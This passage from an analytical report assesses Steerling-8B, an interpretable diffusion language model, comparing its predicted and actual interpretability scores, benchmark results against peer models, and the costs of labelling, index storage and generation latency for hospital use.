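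Predicting its loss to within 0.11 over that distance is a good result for planning. But at the fitted slope, lowering the loss from 2.72 to 2.61 would take about 1.8 times the compute, so an error of this size could hide a substantial performance penalty. The prediction also covers only the interpretable family, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary model would have done better.

Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because a trained mask makes input attribution valid, but the study compares diffusion models only with other diffusion models, so it doesn't measure any performance lost by choosing diffusion. Comparing their losses with those of autoregressive models would be misleading, because a diffusion model's loss is an estimated upper bound. Changing only the estimation method raised the irreducible loss of the ordinary diffusion models from 1.9 to 3.4.

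### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues also report that all four of their interpretability measures improve with compute. They predicted Steerling-8B's scores once from compute alone and once from model size and the amount of training text as separate variables.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
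| Match between labels and tokens, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap of known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The fourth measure, the concept loss, matched both predictions at 0.002. Madsen and colleagues say that overlap was better than predicted. This is true of the prediction from compute alone, but overlap was much worse than the other prediction, which came from the method that had fitted the small models better.

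The measures also improve with different uses of the same training budget. Larger models detect concepts better and keep known and unknown concepts further apart, while more training text improves the match between labels and tokens. A developer who chooses the model size with the lowest loss may therefore give up some interpretability.

### Steerling-8B against its peers

The claim that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of comparable models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute refers to the average of seven tests. The table also gives averages for the versions trained to follow instructions, based on six tests, some of which are not among those seven.

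| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The base versions of the six other models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower. Their instruction versions average 45.4, and Steerling-8B scores 26% lower. The 26% gap is the relevant one for a hospital, which would use the instruction version.

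LLaDA is the model most similar to Steerling-8B, since both are masked diffusion models with 8 billion weights. LLaDA used about twice the compute, and its base version scored ten points higher overall. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, LLaDA scored 65.9% and Steerling-8B scored 46.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaDA scored 70.3% and Steerling-8B scored 44.4%. Steerling-8B did better on two of the seven tests, one on science questions and one on everyday physical reasoning.

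These gaps don't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance either, because the models also differ in their data and training. Steerling-8B's pretraining included only slightly more than 100 billion tokens of mathematics and code, and a masking schedule that hid too much of the text lowered its MMLU score by roughly a quarter from its best. Training on just 10 billion tokens of a better mixture, with a schedule that hid less text, raised its MMLU score from 29.8% to 41.6%, and a mixture with more mathematics raised its GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.1%.

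The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can perform as well as some ordinary models from 2023 and 2024. Measuring how much the module itself lowers performance would require training an ordinary diffusion model of the same size on the same data with the same schedule. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours, and pretraining the ordinary model would take nearly as many.

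### Labels, storage and waiting time

Developers have to label the training text, a step that ordinary models don't need. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so labelling 1.5 trillion tokens with Atlas's annotator, which has roughly 0.6 billion weights, took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. This is about 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. Developers also have to build and check the list of concepts. If a hospital later wanted separate labels for children's and adults' doses, someone would have to label the text again and retrain the model.

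The index for training data attribution takes up about 808 GB on disk, some 50 times as much as Steerling-8B's weights, which need about 16 GB at two bytes each. Without compression, the stored lists would need about 45 terabytes. The software reads only the parts of the index that a search needs. A hospital that searched the index only during audits could keep it on a separate server.

The concept module adds little to the time it takes to write an answer, since it accounts for only about 3% of the compute per token. Diffusion can add much more. In the benchmark tests, Steerling-8B processed a whole block of 64 positions to fill in each token. An autoregressive model that stores its earlier results processes one new position per token, so Steerling-8B did roughly 64 times as much arithmetic. Chips can process the positions in parallel, so the wait would be less than 64 times as long. Filling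 in several tokens at once would also save time, though it might lower the quality of the text.

Explanations and confidence estimates also add delays. Concept attribution needs almost no extra work because the model has already computed the contributions. Masking each token of a 200-token question separately takes 200 more runs. Grouping ten sampled answers by meaning takes up to 90 judgements on top of the ten runs. A hospital could therefore use a written probability or a probe for every dose and keep repeated sampling for doubtful cases.

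### How far these designs are from leading models

Steerling-8B is the largest of the readable designs. PRISM has reached 1.6 billion weights, and weight-sparse models remain interpretable only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. The developers of the leading models of late 2026 don't publish their training compute, but Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. That is 500 times the compute used to train Steerling-8B, so predicting how much interpretability would reduce the performance of even a leading 2024 model would mean extrapolating far beyond any existing test.

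Madsen and colleagues expect the concept module to make up less than 1% of the weights in a leading model. This assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, but they also hope to expand it into the millions. Each labelled concept in Steerling-8B needs two lists of 4,096 weights, so a million of them would add about 8.2 billion weights and double the model's size. Compressing the labelled concepts, as Guide Labs already does with the unknown ones, would reduce that number. Compressing the unknown concepts did not measurably harm a smaller model's ability, but it lowered the contribution score.
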